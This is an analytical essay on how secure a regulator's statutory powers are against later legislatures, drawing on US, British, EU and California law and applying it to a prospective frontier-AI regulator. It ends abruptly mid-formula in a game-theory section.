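# How secure are a regulator's legal powers against the legislature that granted them?

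## What it means to strip a regulator of its powers, and what might prevent it

Regulators, such as securities commissions and nuclear inspectorates, are public bodies that make and enforce rules for an industry or activity. Most regulators, and many courts, get their powers from ordinary laws passed by a legislature. Stripping means removing or restricting, by any legislative instrument, a power that a regulator or court already holds. The term comes from American debates about "jurisdiction stripping", in which Congress bars courts from hearing a class of cases. Regulators can be stripped of powers in the same way, and they usually have less protection than courts.

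Some regulators keep their powers for generations, while others lose them within a few years. Legislatures are now deciding whether to create powers over the developers of the most capable AI models, and the value of those powers would depend partly on how long they are likely to last.

### The default rule

Under an old principle, one legislature cannot bind its successors. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) traces the principle's modern American form to *United States v. Winstar* (1996), where the Supreme Court took it from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. The Court had already applied the principle in 1879, in a case about the town of Canfield, which Ohio's legislature had "permanently established" as a county seat. It held that the word "permanently" could not stop a later legislature from moving the seat. The principle also implies the last-in-time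 rule, under which the later of two flatly contradictory statutes is the law.

The principle has an exception, but it does not protect regulators. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), which Oregon State University's *The Contracts Clause* reprints in part, Georgia had sold public land through a corrupt statute and a new legislature had rescinded the sale. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a legislature may repeal its predecessor's general laws, but he would not let it take back land that buyers already owned. An agency has bought nothing and holds no contract, so a legislature can repeal the statute that grants its powers like any other general law.

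Posner and Vermeule argue that courts should drop the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. Their example is a law that bans bicycles in a park, with a second clause under which only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban. A simple majority could repeal the second clause first and then the ban, so they would have the clause protect itself as well. Entrenching laws this way would let governments make credible promises, for instance to lenders. Courts still apply the rule.

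Even if the entrenched ban on bicycles in the park were valid, a hostile majority could evade it. It could redefine "bicycle" to exclude modern machines, order the park police to concentrate on litter, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". Posner and Vermeule reply that courts routinely see through such devices. That may be true where courts have a superior rule to enforce, but an ordinary statute has no such rule above it, and legislatures do weaken regulators in ways that closely resemble each of these tricks.

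### The forms of stripping

- Repeal removes the law that grants the power. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law built on notices to consumers, a change that, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), cost the original many of its safety and testing requirements in the view of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.
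- Exemption takes an industry or product out of the regulator's reach. In 2000 Congress excluded most privately traded derivatives from oversight by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.
- Transfer gives the power to another body. In 2010 Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen savings banks, and divided its work among three other bank regulators.
- A sunset makes the power lapse on a set date. A draft federal AI bill of June 2026, which Broadband Breakfast described in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), would have ended its own audit duties after three years unless Congress renewed them.
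- A funding cut leaves the power and removes the means. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the ceiling on what the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may draw from the central bank.
- A rider, a provision attached to a spending bill, forbids the agency to use money for a stated purpose. From 1992 Congress barred the federal firearms bureau from spending anything on individuals' applications to regain their gun rights, although the statute allowing such applications stayed in force.
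- Disapproval cancels a single rule. In 2001 Congress struck down a workplace ergonomics rule, and under the Congressional Review Act the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again without a new law.
- Preemption displaces the law of a lower government, and with it that government's regulator. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended state control of airline fares. "Floor preemption" is milder and displaces only state rules weaker than the federal one.
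- Limits on court review take cases away from judges. The Norris–La Guardia Act of 1932 withdrew from federal courts most of their power to issue injunctions in labour disputes. Here the court is the loser, and an agency whose decisions escape review may come out stronger.

Legislators can combine preemption with funding cuts. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 was meant to preempt those laws, and it would have done so by taking money from states that enforced them, as Butler (2025) explains in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

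The forms also differ in how hard they are to pass. Repeal requires a new law, which must get past every veto point, meaning every stage at which someone can stop a bill. The most familiar one in the US Senate is the filibuster, which for most bills takes 60 of 100 votes to overcome. A disapproval resolution cannot be filibustered if the Senate acts within the statutory deadline. A rider is attached to a spending bill that Congress has to pass in some form to keep the government open. Once a sunset date is in the statute, opponents of the regulator need only block renewal, and the veto points that would have protected a permanent power help them do it. A count of outright repeals will therefore understate how often regulators lose power, and a power that looks intact in the statute book may have had no budget for decades.

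Executive action can also weaken a regulator without any act of the legislature. A president may dismiss officials or decline to enforce a law, but the statutory power survives for a successor to use. The American dispute over state AI laws shows how executive action differs from legislation. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made some federal broadband money conditional on those laws. Yet in March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress to preempt them, as the Associated Press reported in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The order could put pressure on states, but displacing their laws across the board required a statute.

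Court rulings can also weaken a regulator. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act did not authorise the Environmental Protection Agency to set emission limits that would push electricity generation away from coal. Congress can reverse such a ruling by granting the power in clearer words. These cases differ from stripping, even though the regulator ends up weaker in all of them, because the restraints on a president or a judge are different from those on a legislature. A custom against firing a central bank's governor, for example, may not stop lawmakers from rewriting the bank's charter.

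### Law, convention and political cost

Law stops a legislature from stripping a regulator of its powers where a constitution forbids the measure and a court will refuse to give it effect. A convention might also stop it. A convention is an unwritten rule that officials follow because they believe they are obliged to, although no court enforces it. Legislators might also hold back because they expect to lose votes, money, allies or time, whether or not anyone thinks stripping the regulator is wrong.

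In 1981, Canada's Supreme Court drew an unusually sharp line between law and convention. The federal government wanted the country's constitution amended and transferred from British to Canadian control without the provinces' consent. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Patriation Reference* recounts that the court found the plan legal, but found that it would breach a constitutional convention where it affected provincial powers. Both findings could be true because breaking a law and breaching a convention have different consequences. Dissenting judges, quoted in the case note *Resolution to amend the Constitution*, explained that courts restrain breaches of law, while the sanction for breaching a convention is political.

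The border between convention and political cost is much harder to draw. Vermeule (2013), in *Conventions in Court*, begins with what a convention is not. American presidents pardon a turkey every Thanksgiving, and nobody sensible would be outraged if one stopped. That is a habit. A convention needs regular conduct and a sense of obligation behind it, and he allows the obligation to be "thick", where officials have absorbed the rule as a matter of political morality, or "thin", where they obey because they fear retaliation or defeat at the polls. (Vermeule, in *Conventions of Agency Independence*, uses the same scheme to explain why presidents leave certain officials in post.)

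Thin obligation looks much like political cost. One way to distinguish them is by the source of the cost. A senator who spares a food inspectorate because meat exporters in her state need its certificates is responding only to political cost. If she spares it because colleagues and voters, including those who gain nothing from this inspectorate, would punish an attack on any inspectorate's independence, the cost she fears comes from a convention that other people hold. Her own motives may be the same in both cases, but the convention will still restrain her if the meat trade changes, while the exporters' needs may not.

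### Jennings's test

Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, proposed deciding whether a convention exists by asking what the precedents are, whether the people who set them believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule.

The two-term limit on American presidents, before it became law, is a simple example. The precedents were strong: George Washington stepped down after two terms, and no president won a third until 1940. The evidence that politicians believed the limit was binding is more mixed. *Historical Gloss, Constitutional Conventions, and the Judicial Separation of Powers* (Bradley and Siegel, 2016) cites a 1916 textbook that placed the limit in the "unwritten constitution", but also an Oxford scholar, Herbert Horwill, who wrote in 1925 that the usage was too weak to deter an ambitious man altogether. Several presidents had considered seeking a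 third term. There was also a reason for the limit, since it guarded against a president staying in office for life. On balance the rule passes, though it is unclear how strongly politicians felt bound by it.

Horwill's doubt proved sound when Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term in 1940 and won, and then won a fourth. No court had grounds to stop him, and voters did not punish him, perhaps because, on one account Vermeule cites, people thought the rule did not apply amid economic distress and rumours of war. In response, the Twenty-Second Amendment, ratified in 1951, wrote the two-term limit into the Constitution. A convention can therefore meet Jennings's test and still fail the first time a popular leader has a strong motive to break it.

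Vermeule rejects Jennings's third question, whether there is a good reason for the rule, as part of the definition of a convention. He argues that people need settled rules because they disagree about reasons, so a test that demands a good reason assumes away that disagreement. He adds that most Commonwealth theorists do not treat a good reason as a requirement. He seems right about the definition, but a good reason is still useful evidence that a convention exists. This is particularly so for a new kind of regulator with no precedents to examine, since officials are more likely to extend an old rule to a new body if they can see what the rule is for.

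### Why an unstripped power proves little

If legislatures have left a regulator's power intact for fifty years, a norm may protect that power, veto points may have stopped those who wanted to remove it, or nobody may have wanted to remove it. The record looks the same in all three cases, but the forecasts differ. Veto points stop protecting the power once one party wins enough seats to overcome them. If nobody has wanted to remove the power, it is safe only until the regulator makes a powerful enemy.

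Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, with 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. That is a majority, but four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If the new Congress leaves an agency's powers alone, the filibuster could be the reason, rather than a principled objection to removing them.

Judges have disagreed about whether the fact that a power has never been used is evidence that it doesn't exist. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court could find no earlier case of Congress using retroactive legislation to undo a final court judgment, and reasoned that such long restraint would be "amazing" unless people had understood the practice to be forbidden. Twenty years later, a federal trial judge faced the argument that no one had ever brought a lawsuit like the one before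 her, and replied that declining to use an option does not show that it was unavailable. Bradley and Siegel, who cite both cases, say that inaction counts towards a norm if normative concerns motivated it, but not if the issue had never come up.

Attempts to strip an institution of its powers provide some evidence about what might prevent it. In 2015 a congressman introduced a bill to take marriage cases away from the federal courts. It won little support, although same-sex marriage had many critics in Congress. Indifference is a poor explanation, since those critics plainly had a motive, but it is unclear whether they thought the method improper or merely thought the bill would fail. Introducing a bill also takes little effort, and a sponsor may want only the publicity.

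The most telling case would be a majority that had both the motive and the votes to act but held back. Roosevelt's 1937 proposal to enlarge the Supreme Court, which had been striking down his economic programme, comes close. Democrats held 75 of the Senate's 96 seats, yet seven of the ten senators who signed the committee report against the plan were Democrats. Politics could explain even this case. Vermeule has suggested that very large majorities create a fear of too much power in too few hands, and the Court had by then begun to uphold Roosevelt's laws, which weakened the motive for enlarging it.

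Objections to the method are harder to attribute to self-interest when they come from people who favour the result. Senator George Norris agreed with the substance of Roosevelt's plan but opposed it because he thought a constitutional amendment was the only proper route. An opponent of the New Deal who defended judicial independence in 1937 was also defending his own side's interests, whereas Norris was giving up something he wanted. Bradley and Siegel give extra weight to objections that cross party lines for the same reason.

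If a hostile majority could have used a legislative procedure that avoids the filibuster but did not, the filibuster cannot explain why the regulator kept its powers.

Politicians' public statements are weaker evidence than any of this, because appeals to principle are easy to make and may hide other motives. Private papers are better evidence. Bradley and Siegel rely on internal Justice Department memoranda from the 1930s and 1980s in which officials advising their superiors treated taking jurisdiction from the Supreme Court as constitutionally doubtful. They caution that officials who expect historians to read their memoranda may write for that audience.

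## Legal evidence: what constitutions and courts allow a legislature to remove

American disputes over how far law restrains a legislature have mostly concerned the federal courts. These courts have more support in the constitutional text than any regulator does, but their protection is still partial and disputed.

### Congress and the federal courts

Article III of the US Constitution creates only the Supreme Court and lets Congress decide whether to set up any others. Since Congress did not have to create the lower federal courts, it may also choose which cases they hear. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Sheldon v. Sill* (1850), holding that a court created by statute has only the jurisdiction that a statute gives it.

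Congress's power over the Supreme Court is less clear. A few kinds of case, such as disputes between states, begin there, and on the usual view Congress cannot take them away. Almost everything else arrives on appeal, and the Court holds its appellate jurisdiction "with such Exceptions, and under such Regulations as the Congress shall make". Read literally, this Exceptions Clause lets Congress remove as much of the appellate jurisdiction as it likes.

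The leading case is *Ex parte McCardle* (1869). The army, which governed much of the South after the Civil War, arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, over articles attacking military rule. He asked a federal court for habeas corpus, which makes the government justify holding a prisoner. He lost and appealed to the Supreme Court under an 1867 statute. After the justices had heard argument, Congress repealed the provision that allowed the appeal because it feared they would find military government unconstitutional. The justices dismissed the case, holding that the Exceptions Clause expressly gave Congress this power and that they were "not at liberty to inquire into the motives of the legislature".

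The justices qualified this victory for Congress at the end of their opinion, noting that the repeal had closed only one route to the Court and that an older one remained open. Within months Edward Yerger, another prisoner of the army in Mississippi, used the older route, and the Court held that it could hear his case. Bradley and Siegel suggest in *Court-Stripping, Court-Packing, and Court-Defying* (2026) that *McCardle* may therefore support only the modest rule that Congress may close one route to the Supreme Court while another stays open. They also doubt how much weight the decision deserves, given the pressure on the justices. Congress passed the repeal over President Andrew Johnson's veto while it was trying to remove him from office, and the Chief Justice was presiding over those proceedings.

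*United States v. Klein* (1872) limited Congress's power to take cases away from the courts. The government had seized and sold a Southerner's cotton during the Civil War, and a statute promised the proceeds to owners who had been loyal. The Court of Claims accepted this owner's presidential pardon as proof of loyalty and awarded his estate the money. Congress then attached a rider to a spending bill, requiring judges to treat acceptance of such a pardon as proof of disloyalty and requiring the Supreme Court to dismiss, for lack of jurisdiction, any case that a claimant had won by relying on one. The Court struck the rider down. It reasoned that Congress was deciding the cases itself rather than withdrawing a class of cases, because the justices would still have had to examine each claim, find the pardon and then rule for the government. It also objected that Congress was cancelling the effect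 of pardons, which belong to the president.

In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), an individual right prevented Congress from removing cases from the courts. Two years earlier, Congress had barred every court from hearing habeas petitions by foreigners held at the Guantanamo Bay naval base. The justices struck down the bar by five votes to four. They relied on a separate clause of the Constitution, which forbids suspending habeas corpus except in rebellion or invasion, and found that the limited review Congress had left in place was an inadequate substitute. The Court might well have upheld a bar on cases that did not involve such a right.

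The most recent of these rulings left the law less settled. David Patchak lived near a site in Michigan where a Native American tribe planned a casino, and he sued over the federal government's decision to take the land into trust. In 2012 the Supreme Court let his suit go ahead. Two years later Congress passed a law under which any federal lawsuit about that land "shall be promptly dismissed". In *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018) six justices upheld this law but disagreed about why. Four, led by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought Congress had changed the law by removing jurisdiction, and that it could do so even if this affected only one pending case. The other two thought Congress had merely restored the government's immunity from such suits. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for three dissenters, objected that Congress had picked the winner of a particular lawsuit. No opinion had five votes, so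 it remains uncertain how far Congress may go under *Klein*.

### The essential functions thesis

None of these cases decided whether Congress could close every route to the Supreme Court on a whole subject, such as abortion or school prayer. Henry Hart, a scholar of the federal courts, suggested in 1953 that it could not, because exceptions must not destroy "the essential role of the Supreme Court in the constitutional plan". Leonard Ratner gave the idea a more definite form in 1960. Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

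1. The Constitution itself creates the Supreme Court and gives it some share of the judicial power. Lower federal courts exist only if Congress wants them.
2. The Constitution also makes federal law supreme over state law. That requires some body that can overrule state courts when they disregard federal law, and settle the matter when courts in different states read it differently.
3. The Supreme Court is the only body certain to exist that can do both. The framers who argued over whether to have lower federal courts all assumed that it would hear appeals from state courts.
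4. A power to make exceptions presupposes a rule that survives them.
5. Congress may therefore regulate the Court's appeals, but may not stop it from keeping federal law supreme and uniform.

In Ratner's view, Congress cannot constitutionally bar the Supreme Court from hearing every case on a particular subject. The failed 2015 bill would have done this for marriage cases.

Critics mostly attack the fourth premise. The Exceptions Clause has no stated limit, and Gerald Gunther complained that supporters of the thesis had confused "the familiar with the necessary". Charles Black, who usually favoured arguments from the structure of the Constitution, thought that here the structure supported the opposite conclusion. He argued that unelected judges can legitimately strike down laws in a democracy only because Congress could take the cases from them.

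The history partly supports both sides. Until 1914 the Supreme Court could not review a state court's decision that struck down a state law under the federal Constitution, so for 125 years the country lacked part of the uniformity that Ratner called essential. Defenders of his view reply that the gap was small, because the Court could take up the question as soon as another state's courts decided it the opposite way. This seems a good answer on supremacy but a weaker one on uniformity, since a single over-eager state court might have gone uncorrected for years. In Ratner's favor, Congress has hardly ever tried to bar review of a subject completely. In 1831 a House committee proposed ending the Supreme Court's review of state courts, and the House rejected the proposal by a wide margin.

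Bradley and Siegel think that supporters of the thesis have drawn it too narrowly. Scholars had agreed on supremacy and uniformity without explaining why those functions are essential and others are not. They propose that a function is essential if some part of government must perform it and the Court is generally best placed to do so. By that test, the essential functions also include protecting basic rights, checking the political branches (above all the president), breaking deadlocks between Congress and the president, and policing elections. Bradley and Siegel also use the thesis to argue against court-packing, which means adding justices to take ideological control of the Court. Most supporters of the thesis had assumed that packing was lawful because the Constitution sets no number of justices. Bradley and Siegel find it odd that these supporters read the text literally on that point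 but so freely on jurisdiction.

The inconsistency is real, but their test has drawbacks. Supremacy and uniformity follow fairly directly from the text, and one can usually tell whether a bill would defeat them, but opinions on whether the Court is the best check on a president can shift with politics. Bradley and Siegel note that many on the American left criticised judicial review during the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, and that the left's support for the Court may rise again, depending on how the justices act in the coming terms. A longer list of functions also makes it harder to answer the critics' complaint that the thesis appears nowhere in the text.

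The Supreme Court has never adopted even the narrow version. Hart explained that the Court had never had occasion to. The executive branch has endorsed the thesis, though Roberts, as a young Justice Department lawyer, was assigned to write up the opposing view.

### Whether stripping a court works

Even if Congress has the power to strip courts of jurisdiction, it may not be able to use that power to get the policy it wants. Epps and Trammell argue in *The False Promise of Jurisdiction Stripping* (2023) that in most circumstances it cannot, at least beyond the very short term. One proposal to use the power came in July 2022, when ten House Democrats asked their leaders to add a clause to federal abortion-rights legislation removing the Supreme Court's appellate jurisdiction over that legislation.

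If Congress had done so, a state that wanted to keep its abortion ban could have continued prosecuting doctors, and its own courts would have decided whether the federal law was valid. Some would surely have sided with the state, and the Supreme Court could not have corrected them. Lower courts would also have kept applying the Supreme Court's precedents, which the Court could no longer revise, so the clause might have preserved the doctrine its sponsors disliked. Enforcing a federal law of this kind also requires judges to order officials to obey it. The justices might also have refused to apply the clause. They have found ways around apparent bars since Yerger's case, including in *Felker v. Turpin* (1996), where they read a new limit on prisoners' appeals as leaving their older habeas power intact.

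Epps and Trammell concede that jurisdiction stripping can gain Congress time. It gave military government a chance to take hold in the South after the Civil War, gave a young labour movement room to grow in the 1930s, and helped the federal government fight inflation during the Second World War. Congress can also use it to warn judges or draw public attention to an issue, but it cannot count on any of these benefits.

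Regulators get little of this practical protection. A court can still rule on whether a law removing its jurisdiction is valid, but a regulator has no such say over the repeal of its powers. Congress also doesn't need the regulator's help after the repeal, because firms can just stop complying. The nearest equivalent to the defiant state court is a state agency or private plaintiff that steps in for the federal regulator, and Congress can stop both with preemption.

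### What US law protects when Congress strips a regulator

The argument for the Supreme Court starts from the Court's place in the Constitution. No federal regulator has such a place, though many would pass Bradley and Siegel's test for an essential function. Somebody has to inspect nuclear reactors, for example, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is probably better placed to do it than anyone else. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court said that an agency literally has no power to act until Congress confers it. Courts have developed no doctrine requiring Congress to leave that power in place.

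The law does require Congress to pass a statute if it wants to remove an agency's powers. From the 1930s Congress had enacted nearly 300 "legislative vetoes", many of which let one chamber alone cancel an executive decision, but the Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Since then an agency's opponents have needed both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress also may not use a statute to punish named individuals. In 1943 it attached a rider to a spending bill that cut off the salaries of three officials it suspected of subversion, two of them at the Federal Communications Commission. The Court held the rider void in *United States v. Lovett* (1946), and the officials won their back pay, though they would have had no case if Congress had instead abolished the work they did.

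### Dismissing officials and removing powers

Two decisions of 29 June 2026 changed the law on who controls American regulators. For ninety years Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court upheld for-cause protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud. For-cause protection allows a president to dismiss an official only for specified reasons, here inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of those reasons. Slaughter sued and at first won. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the appeals court thought the government had "no likelihood of success" against a unanimous precedent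 directly on point.

The government won in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), where the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the FTC's for-cause protection violated the separation of powers, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot answer to voters for officials he is unable to dismiss. Under some 80 statutes, the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties, and Roberts held that all of this is executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, replied that Congress had built dozens of commissions on the old rule, with little objection from more than a dozen presidents. She expected most of them to come under presidential control, including the nuclear, energy and product-safety regulators.

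Roberts left the Federal Reserve, the central bank, out of the ruling, along with bodies that exercise no executive power, such as one that only gathers information to help Congress legislate. He left open whether the ruling covers specialised courts like the Tax Court.

The Supreme Court considered the central bank's position in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, over alleged mortgage fraud, and a lower court had ordered that she stay in post while she contested the dismissal. The justices left that order in force by five votes to four. They held that judges may review whether a president really has cause, that cause requires something serious enough to show unfitness for the job, and that Cook was entitled to notice of the charge and a chance to answer it. A social media post demanding her resignation did not count as notice.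 They also held that Congress may protect board members from dismissal without cause, because it had likewise shielded the first two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, from presidential control.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that this last question was not in the case. The government had expressly declined to challenge the protection, so neither side had briefed the point, and she thought it deserved far more than a few paragraphs. She also found the two rulings hard to reconcile. In *Slaughter* the Court said that an agency exercises executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The Federal Reserve enforces banking laws against private parties, so she asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception for the Federal Reserve. She also questioned whether all the Federal Reserve's existing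 powers were close enough to monetary policy to fall within the exception, and whether other agencies might use their own histories to claim one. Sotomayor raised a similar question from the opposite side, asking why political interference would be dangerous only in monetary policy.

Barrett seems right that the reasoning is thin, and only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majority opinions in full. The exception is safer than this suggests, however, because only Thomas argued that the Federal Reserve's protection is unconstitutional. The other three dissenters in *Cook* thought the Court should not have decided the question. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* treats the constitutional point as part of the holding.

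*Slaughter* and *Cook* together settle that a president may dismiss the heads of most regulators at will, but Federal Reserve governors only for cause. They do not decide what powers Congress may take away from a regulator, though the justices wrote as if its right to do so was not in doubt. Roberts wrote in *Cook* that any change to the Federal Reserve's scheme "must come from Congress, not the courts". In *Slaughter* he noted that when the Supreme Court finds a for-cause clause invalid, it has usually removed the clause and left the rest of the statute standing. Sotomayor agreed that the ruling did not eliminate the FTC. The commission keeps its powers, but the president now controls the people who use them.

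Independence from the president had never protected a regulator from Congress. Roberts made the point that an agency shielded from the president tends to fall further under Congress's influence, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and dissented in *Slaughter*.

*Slaughter* may still change how often Congress takes powers away from regulators. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have granted so much power had it known that presidents would come to control it, and how Congress would respond now, "if realistically it can". Sotomayor thought Congress had little hope of doing so. To take a power away from an agency, Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and a president who commands the agency has a reason to veto. The ruling therefore probably makes repeal harder when the president values the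 agency's powers. A president who dislikes the agency's work would sign a repeal, but he may not need one. The ruling probably makes the powers less effective under him anyway, because he can appoint people who leave them unused.

### What the rulings mean for a new AI agency

A frontier-AI regulator is a public body with legal power over the developers of the most capable AI models. If Congress created one that wrote binding rules and fined companies for breaking them, *Slaughter* would apply to it directly. Congress could write for-cause removal protection into the statute, but a president could disregard it.

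A body that only tested models developers submitted voluntarily and reported its findings to Congress might keep its independence, since Roberts distinguished gathering information for Congress from enforcing the law. If it could compel access to models and penalise refusal, courts would probably treat it as executive. Congress could therefore give the testing to an independent body and the enforcement to an ordinary agency under the president. A president would then find it harder to suppress the findings, though nobody could force the enforcement agency to act on them. Specialised judges who heard disputes over licences might also keep secure tenure, because *Slaughter* leaves that question open.

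Housing the regulator inside the Federal Reserve would probably not protect it. Chief Justice Roberts made clear in a footnote in *Cook* that the Supreme Court was not approving new regulatory powers for the Fed that have little to do with monetary policy.

The drafters would also need to decide what happens if a court strikes down the agency's independence. By default, the agency would keep its powers, but under the president's control. Legislators who would trust only an independent body with such powers could instead write the law so that the powers lapse, but then a court ruling could remove them as completely as a hostile Congress could.

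A state legislature has more freedom than Congress to structure a regulator, because *Slaughter* interprets the federal Constitution's grant of power to the president and does not govern how states organize their own executives. But federal law can preempt a state regulator's powers.

None of these designs would stop a later Congress from repealing the powers. A statute can protect a regulator a little by giving it its own income. Opponents often attach riders to annual spending bills, but a regulator like the Federal Reserve does not depend on those bills, so they have to change its statute instead. Congress did this in 2025 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was funded in a similar way.

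### British courts and ouster clauses

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they have had some success in defending their own powers against "ouster clauses", which bar courts from reviewing a public body's decisions. In *Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1969), a mining company that had lost property in Egypt during the Suez crisis challenged the commission's refusal to compensate it. Under the statute, no court could question the commission's "determination". The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by three votes to two that the commission had misread its own rules so badly that it had made no real determination, and that the clause therefore did not apply.

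Parliament later used stronger words when it set up the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. It excluded challenges even to the tribunal's decisions about its own jurisdiction. In *R (Privacy International) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2019) the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the wording still did not exclude review for legal mistakes. Three of the majority also suggested that judges might decline to give full effect to an ouster clause however clearly Parliament wrote it. That suggestion was not necessary to the result, so it does not bind later courts.

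Parliament tested this in a limited way with the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022. The Act bars nearly all challenges to certain decisions of the Upper Tribunal, a senior body that handles immigration, welfare and other appeals. This time the drafters spelled out what they were excluding and left exceptions for bad faith and gravely unfair procedure. The High Court gave effect to the clause in *R (Oceana) v Upper Tribunal* (2023). On this evidence, Parliament can remove a court's power of review if it uses very plain words and keeps the exclusion limited, but nobody knows whether the courts would accept a clause that removed review entirely.

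The judges could resist because an ouster clause leaves the public body in place, still making decisions that a court can find invalid. A statute that abolishes a regulator gives judges nothing comparable to interpret. The Public Bodies Act 2011 let ministers abolish listed bodies by order, subject to Parliament's approval.

### Regulators with treaty or constitutional status

Higher law protects some regulators. The European Union's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights require an independent authority to oversee compliance with data protection rules. After adopting a new constitution, Hungary replaced its data protection supervisor, András Jóri, with a new authority from January 2012, nearly three years before his term was due to end. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending his term early. The judges reasoned that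 if a government could cut a supervisor's term short, the threat alone might lead the supervisor to comply in advance with the government's wishes.

The ruling binds a national legislature even when it acts through its own constitution. No American agency could get such protection against Congress. But the judges accepted that Hungary could reorganise its authority if it let the supervisor serve out his term, and the judgment did not reinstate Jóri. The treaties guarantee that an independent authority will exist and will oversee compliance, but they don't guarantee its power to fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. That power comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU's own legislature can amend without changing the treaties. The European Central Bank is better protected, because the treaties set out its main tasks as well as its independence. They do neither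 for the EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models. The office is part of the European Commission and works under an ordinary EU law, the AI Act.

California's constitution establishes the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, and gives it power to set rates, inspect records and hold hearings. The legislature cannot abolish the commission by ordinary law, because that would take a constitutional amendment. Two-thirds of each chamber can put an amendment on the ballot, as can campaigners who gather enough signatures, and a majority of voters must then approve it. A 2016 proposal to remove the commission from the constitution never reached the voters.

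But state legislators can narrow the commission's field without amending the constitution. In 2012 they barred it from regulating telephone calls made over the internet, though it kept all its constitutional powers over everyone else. The ban was set to expire in January 2020 and they did not renew it, so the expiry date, unusually, worked in the regulator's favour. The state constitution does not protect the commission from Congress, because a valid federal statute overrides it.

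An AI regulator with the same status would be hard to abolish, but its opponents could still exempt particular models or companies. If the regulator oversees only a handful of developers, one exemption might remove most of its work.

| Institution | Source of its powers | What it takes to remove them |
|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court (appeals) | US Constitution, subject to the Exceptions Clause | An ordinary law can close some routes; whether it can close every route on a subject is disputed |
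| Lower US federal courts | Federal statutes | An ordinary law, unless it dictates results or overrides a right such as habeas corpus |
| Federal Trade Commission | About 80 federal statutes | An ordinary law; the president may dismiss its members at will |
| Federal Reserve | Federal statute | An ordinary law; the president may dismiss its governors only for cause |
| British courts' review of public bodies | Common law | An Act of Parliament in very clear words; total exclusion is untested |
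| British regulators | Acts of Parliament | An ordinary Act |
| EU data protection authorities | EU treaties and Charter (existence, independence); EU legislation (specific powers) | Treaty change by every member state for the first; ordinary EU legislation for the second |
| European Central Bank | EU treaties | Treaty change by every member state for its main tasks |
| California Public Utilities Commission | State constitution and state statutes | A constitutional amendment to abolish it; an ordinary state law to exempt an industry; federal preemption for either |

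## Theories of why a majority would leave a regulator's powers alone

If a majority dislikes a regulator's powers and has the votes to repeal them, usually only political reasons will hold it back. Even constitutional limits depend partly on politics. James Madison feared that the rights in the US Constitution would be "parchment barriers" unless officials had their own reasons to respect them, as Levinson and Sachs (2015) note in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, treats it as a puzzle that politicians keep constitutional commitments at all. Most of the answers scholars have developed concern courts, central banks and government debt, and some fit ordinary regulators badly.

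### Parties that take turns in power

Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, explains why a governing party might tolerate independent courts. Each party would like to govern without judicial limits but fears a rival doing the same. If both leave the courts alone while in office, both have some protection in opposition. Stephenson argues that this works only if elections are competitive, the courts' rulings are fairly moderate, and the parties are forward-looking and averse to risk. He reports that a preliminary empirical test supported the model.

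A small repeated game with invented numbers illustrates how these conditions interact. It is not Stephenson's model. In each period, the party in office can strip a power it dislikes and gain *g*. If both parties always hold back, neither gains nor loses anything. Once either party strips a power, both do so whenever they are in office from then on. Each party then gains *g* in each later period in office and loses *c* in each later period in opposition, when its rival strips powers it values. The probability that a party is in opposition in any later period is *q*. The discount factor *d* is how much a party cares about the next period relative to the present one.

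Stripping brings *g* now. Each later period is worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qc* on average, and the weights on all those periods add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is worth zero, so it pays if

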